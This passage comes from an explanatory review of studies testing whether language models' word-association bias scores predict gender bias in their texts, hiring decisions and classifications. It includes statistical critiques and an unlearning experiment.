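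$$S(a) = P(\text{model picks } a \mid \text{male pronoun}) - P(\text{model picks } a \mid \text{female pronoun})$$

They first measured selection bias from the model's next-token predictions, without a task instruction. They then turned the sentences into multiple-choice questions, asked either alone or after three worked examples. In all four models, the selection biases before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher across the 40 occupations. When the models were asked to reason step by step, the correlations were at least 0.97.

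Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and metric on both sides of the comparison, because earlier studies had often compared unlike measures. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also makes a correlation much easier to get, because it is close to asking the same question in two formats. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the scores would predict bias in bedtime stories or hiring decisions.

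The choice of occupations also helps to produce a high correlation. Half of the 40 jobs are stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, and each sentence contrasts one of each. Suppose that the male jobs average +1 and the female jobs −1 on both measures, and that within each group the scores have a standard deviation of $s$ but no relationship between the two measures. The overall correlation is then

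$$r = \frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

With $s = 0.25$, this is 0.94, so a model could have a correlation that high even if its scores before prompting did not help predict which of the 20 male jobs would be the most biased afterwards. Correlations within each group would show whether this happened.

Some prompts reduced the bias without changing its pattern much. When Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a prompt with 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes, with more examples for the most biased jobs, its average selection bias fell from 27.8% to 15.1%. The remaining biases still had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the original ones.

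The researchers also tested prompts that began by reversing the stereotype, with a sentence along the lines of "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women". In Llama 3 8B, this changed the correlation from 0.98 to −0.62, while irrelevant sentences, such as one stating that all people are alive, left it at 0.98. The reversed stereotypes had much less effect in Falcon, where the correlation was still 0.87. An association score that predicts a model's answers well under one prompt may therefore get their direction wrong under another.

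### Patterns across jobs and rankings of models

The results of Lum and colleagues and of Sivakumar and colleagues are compatible, because two measures can correlate strongly across jobs within each model and still rank the models differently. In the following invented example with three models, the association score is positive for male-leaning jobs. The text score is the percentage of male characters minus the percentage of female characters in stories about the job.

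| Job | Model A: association | Model A: texts | Model B: association | Model B: texts | Model C: association | Model C: texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 3.0 | 15 | 1.5 | 30 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Programmer | 1.0 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Librarian | −1.0 | −5 | −0.5 | −10 | −0.2 | −20 |
| Nurse | −3.0 | −15 | −1.5 | −30 | −0.6 | −60 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | 2.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.4 | 40 |

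Within each model, the correlation between the two scores is exactly 1. But across the three models, the correlation between the average scores is −0.94. Model A has the strongest associations and the least biased texts, and Model C has the reverse.

This can happen because each model may convert associations into output at its own rate. If $B_m(a)$ is the association score of model $m$ for job $a$, and $D_m(a)$ is the bias in its output, then

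$$D_m(a) = k_m\,B_m(a) + c_m$$

In the example, $k_m$ takes the values 5, 20 and 100, and $c_m$ is zero. As long as $k_m$ is positive, neither number affects the correlation within a model, but both affect the comparison between models. Safety training, the sampling temperature and the instructions in the prompt could all change these numbers.

The data from Sivakumar and colleagues contain a milder version of this. These are the average sizes of the selection bias, in per cent:

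| Model | Without a task instruction | After three worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 25.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 29.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 11.2 |

Llama 3 8B has the most bias in the first column but the second least in the second column, although the pattern across its jobs stayed almost the same. Llama 3 70B has the least bias in both. The correlation across the four models is 0.85, which is not significant because with only four models it would have to be above 0.95.

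The two kinds of study also seem to disagree because their sample sizes differ. A correlation across 40 occupations is significant at the 5% level if it reaches 0.31, but a correlation across eight models, as in the surname study, must reach about 0.71. If the true correlation across models were 0.5, a study of eight models would find no significant correlation about three times out of four.

The distinction doesn't explain everything, though. Abdullah X also matched ten pairs of elite and common surnames within each model, and the correlation across all 80 combinations of pair and model was only 0.07. The similarity of the two tasks also seems to matter. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two versions of one question, whereas Lum and colleagues compared a single next word with a whole text. In the surname study, the model could use relevant evidence about each candidate instead of the name.

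### Word associations and decisions

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for models whose probabilities aren't public. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. The prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" and asks the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that are stereotypically female, plus the share of Ben's that are stereotypically male, minus 1. If Julia gets six family words and two office words, and Ben gets one family word and five office words, the score is $6/8 + 5/6 - 1 = 0.58$. Assigning the names at random gives a score of zero on average.

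In a second test, the model makes a decision. For example, it invents short profiles of Julia and Ben, then recommends which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Bai and colleagues ran both tests on eight models and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models were biased on both tests. Larger models tended to have stronger associations, but decision bias had no clear relationship with size. This is another sign that ranking models by their association scores may not give the same order as ranking them by bias in their decisions.

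To link the two tests more directly, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete the word list and then make the decision in a single prompt. A one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68 (coefficient 0.986, 95% confidence interval 0.753 to 1.219). If the probability of such a decision was 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1.

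This result is hard to interpret because both tasks are in a single prompt. GPT-4's answers to the word list are already in its context when it makes the decision. If it has just written "Julia" after "wedding", that answer may make it more likely to choose her for the wedding workshop. The correlation might be weaker if the two tasks ran in separate conversations.

The decisions were also forced comparisons, in which one person had to get each role. When Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 was less biased. It approved of female students studying science in 91% of cases and humanities in 100%. The surname study also scored candidates one at a time, which may partly explain why it found so little unequal treatment.

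Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, adapted these tests to medicine and ran them on ten models. Their abstract reports that stronger associations predict discriminatory decisions. But the odds ratios they list for DeepSeek-Chat are below 1, which means that stronger associations made discriminatory decisions less likely. For gender, the odds ratio is 0.055, so if the probability of a discriminatory decision were 50% at an association score of zero, it would be about 5% at a score of 1.

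Jia and colleagues suggest that the odds ratios are below 1 because obvious bias triggers the model's safety training and subtler bias doesn't. An error in coding one of the variables would also produce odds ratios below 1, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it. Their averages by topic don't suggest a simple relationship between associations and decisions either. Associations were strong for socioeconomic status (0.56) and weak for religion (0.18), but decision bias was lowest for socioeconomic status (0.12) and highest for religion (0.40).

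Some researchers think that prompted tests should predict behaviour better than older measures do. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, argue that the measures that failed earlier were taken from inside the model rather than from its answers. Bai and colleagues offer some support for this, since prompted word associations predicted GPT-4's decisions better than a text-embedding measure did. However, the embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, so the comparison was unequal. Abdullah X also measured associations by prompting, but those associations predicted almost nothing.

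An association score measured without reasoning may not describe a model that people use with reasoning switched on. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reran the word test with reasoning and found that it lowered the bias only in some cases. In the medical study, DeepSeek's reasoning model had an average association score of 0.32, compared with 0.47 for its standard model.

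Bias in a model's written reasoning only partly predicts bias in its answers. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, compared the two in five models on the BBQ questions and found a correlation below 0.6 in most cases.

### Hiring audits

Kurita and colleagues warned about the use of language models in hiring, but many audits of prompted models measure only hiring decisions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, changes only the names on résumés and asks direct questions about the candidates, and it explicitly distinguishes this approach from work on word associations. Such audits can reveal unequal treatment, but they can't show whether an association test would have predicted it.

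*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) measured both association scores and the decisions of prompted models. In one part, models acted as recruiters and scored candidates for jobs whose advertisements differed in style. Agentic wording, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness and independence, put female candidates at a disadvantage. The rank-biserial correlation, an effect size that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.31 across all models. The effect was significant in three models individually: DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Phi 3. The WEAT results were consistent with this. Agentic words were closer to male than to female words in two embedding models, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45.

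The two WEAT results agree with the recruiter results only in direction. They come from embedding models and can't explain why some recruiter models had a significant effect and others did not. The study also found a negligible gender effect when the models played job seekers instead of recruiters. The association between agentic words and men was the same in both cases, so it can't by itself predict when a model will treat women differently.

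*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured how far the internal vectors of two Gemma 2 models pointed in directions that represent qualities such as leadership and expertise while the models made hiring decisions. The values were slightly higher for "yes" decisions than for "no" decisions on nearly every quality. In the 9-billion-parameter model, for example, leadership averaged 108.39 for "yes" and 107.90 for "no".

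These differences link an internal association with a decision, but they are very small and don't show that the model was responding to competence. "Experience" had negative values, which were more negative for "yes" decisions. Slightly larger activations overall would also produce this pattern. The comparison also groups candidates by decision, not by gender, so it isn't evidence that gender associations affect hiring.

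Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, report that models can develop new social biases as they make decisions. An association test run beforehand could not detect these biases, however well it measured the associations learned in training.

### Does unlearning a stereotype make decisions fairer?

Correlations can't show whether associations cause unequal treatment. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tried to change the associations and see what happened to decisions. They used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and measured the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers, "women" and "men", scaled to add up to one.

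They then trained three models to reduce the gap. The training made the stereotypical answer less likely and the other answer more likely, penalised any difference between their probabilities, and kept the models' responses to neutral prompts close to the originals. Without the penalty, Gemma 2's probability of giving the stereotypical answer fell from 81% to almost 0%, which reversed the bias.

Arzaghi and colleagues then used the models to classify people from tables of personal data, which they had rewritten as text. The models predicted employment from US census data, whether someone earned more than $50,000, and credit risk in a German dataset. In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned each model for the task rather than only prompting it. The table gives the results for the two larger datasets before and after unlearning. The disparity is the equalised odds difference, which compares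 men's and women's error rates.

| Model | Association gap | Disparity, employment | Disparity, income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 |

Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three fairness metrics. Accuracy did not change significantly. In a second test, Arzaghi and colleagues froze the language models and trained only a simple classifier on the models' vectors. Fairness then improved in 24 of 27 comparisons.

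The improvements were consistent but small. Unlearning removed 85% to 93% of the association gap, but only 4% to 11% of the disparities in the table. If the associations caused most of the unequal treatment, the disparities should have fallen much further. The two reductions were also not closely related across models. Phi-3 had the smallest drop in the association gap, 0.389, but the largest improvement on the employment data.

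Results on the German credit data were less consistent. After unlearning, Llama's equalised odds difference rose from 0.130 to 0.240, and the difference between the shares of men and women who received a positive prediction rose from 0.050 to 0.118. Arzaghi and colleagues suggest that the dataset's small size may explain these erratic results.

The 23 improvements out of 27 are also weaker statistical evidence than they appear. For two of the metrics, eight of the nine comparisons improved (p = 0.019 in a one-sided sign test). For the third, seven of nine improved (p = 0.089). The test assumes that the nine comparisons are independent, but each model and each dataset appears in three of them.

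The classification experiments also lack a control model with the same amount of extra training on unrelated questions, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from weaker gender associations or from the extra training. Arzaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a direct or steadily increasing relationship between the association scores and fairness. Their results are consistent with a modest causal effect, but a tester can't use them to calculate how much fairer a system will become when its association score falls.
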